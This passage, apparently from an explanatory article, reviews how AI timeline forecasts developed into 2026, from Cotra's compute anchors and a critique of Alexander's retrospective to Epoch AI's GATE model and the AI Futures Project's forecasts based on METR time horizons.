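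In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thought that Cotra had been right to expect smooth, measurable progress. He saw only one important break in the trends since her report, in 2024, when developers began giving models more computation while answering. He did not think this was the kind of revolution Yudkowsky had predicted, but he agreed with Yudkowsky's broader conclusion that AI would come before 2050, because either existing methods would succeed early or new ones would replace them. He argued that if only the rates for compute and algorithms had been corrected, Cotra's model would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later.

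His argument against Cotra's short-horizon anchor is flawed. He wrote that METR's results rule it out, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not transformative. But Cotra's horizon is how soon feedback arrives during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. A model might learn to do a week's work from training that gives feedback within minutes. Training runs also have not yet reached the anchor's 10³¹ FLOP, so the absence of transformative AI so far is not evidence against the anchor.

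### What forecasters use now

No prominent model now relies on the human lifetime alone. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, take their compute requirement from Cotra's method, in which the lifetime is one of six anchors. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034. Crox's version of Davidson's model keeps the economics but drops the brain-based compute requirement.

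In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced the brain with METR's time horizons as its anchor because it considered AI's measured performance better evidence. Its model extends the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate all of a leading company's programming. It then estimates how much faster research would go, and how soon AI would become better than people at choosing which experiments to run. As in Cotra's framework, effective compute drives progress in the model, but the model doesn't use her anchors.

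AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers.

Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, so later in 2026 the group added two other measures, the revenue of AI companies and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers with AI worked twice as fast as those without it, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. The present speed-up is uncertain because estimates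 depend heavily on what programmers at AI companies say about their own work.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has also switched to stating her forecasts for software in time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), she said that predictions she had made that January already seemed "much too conservative".
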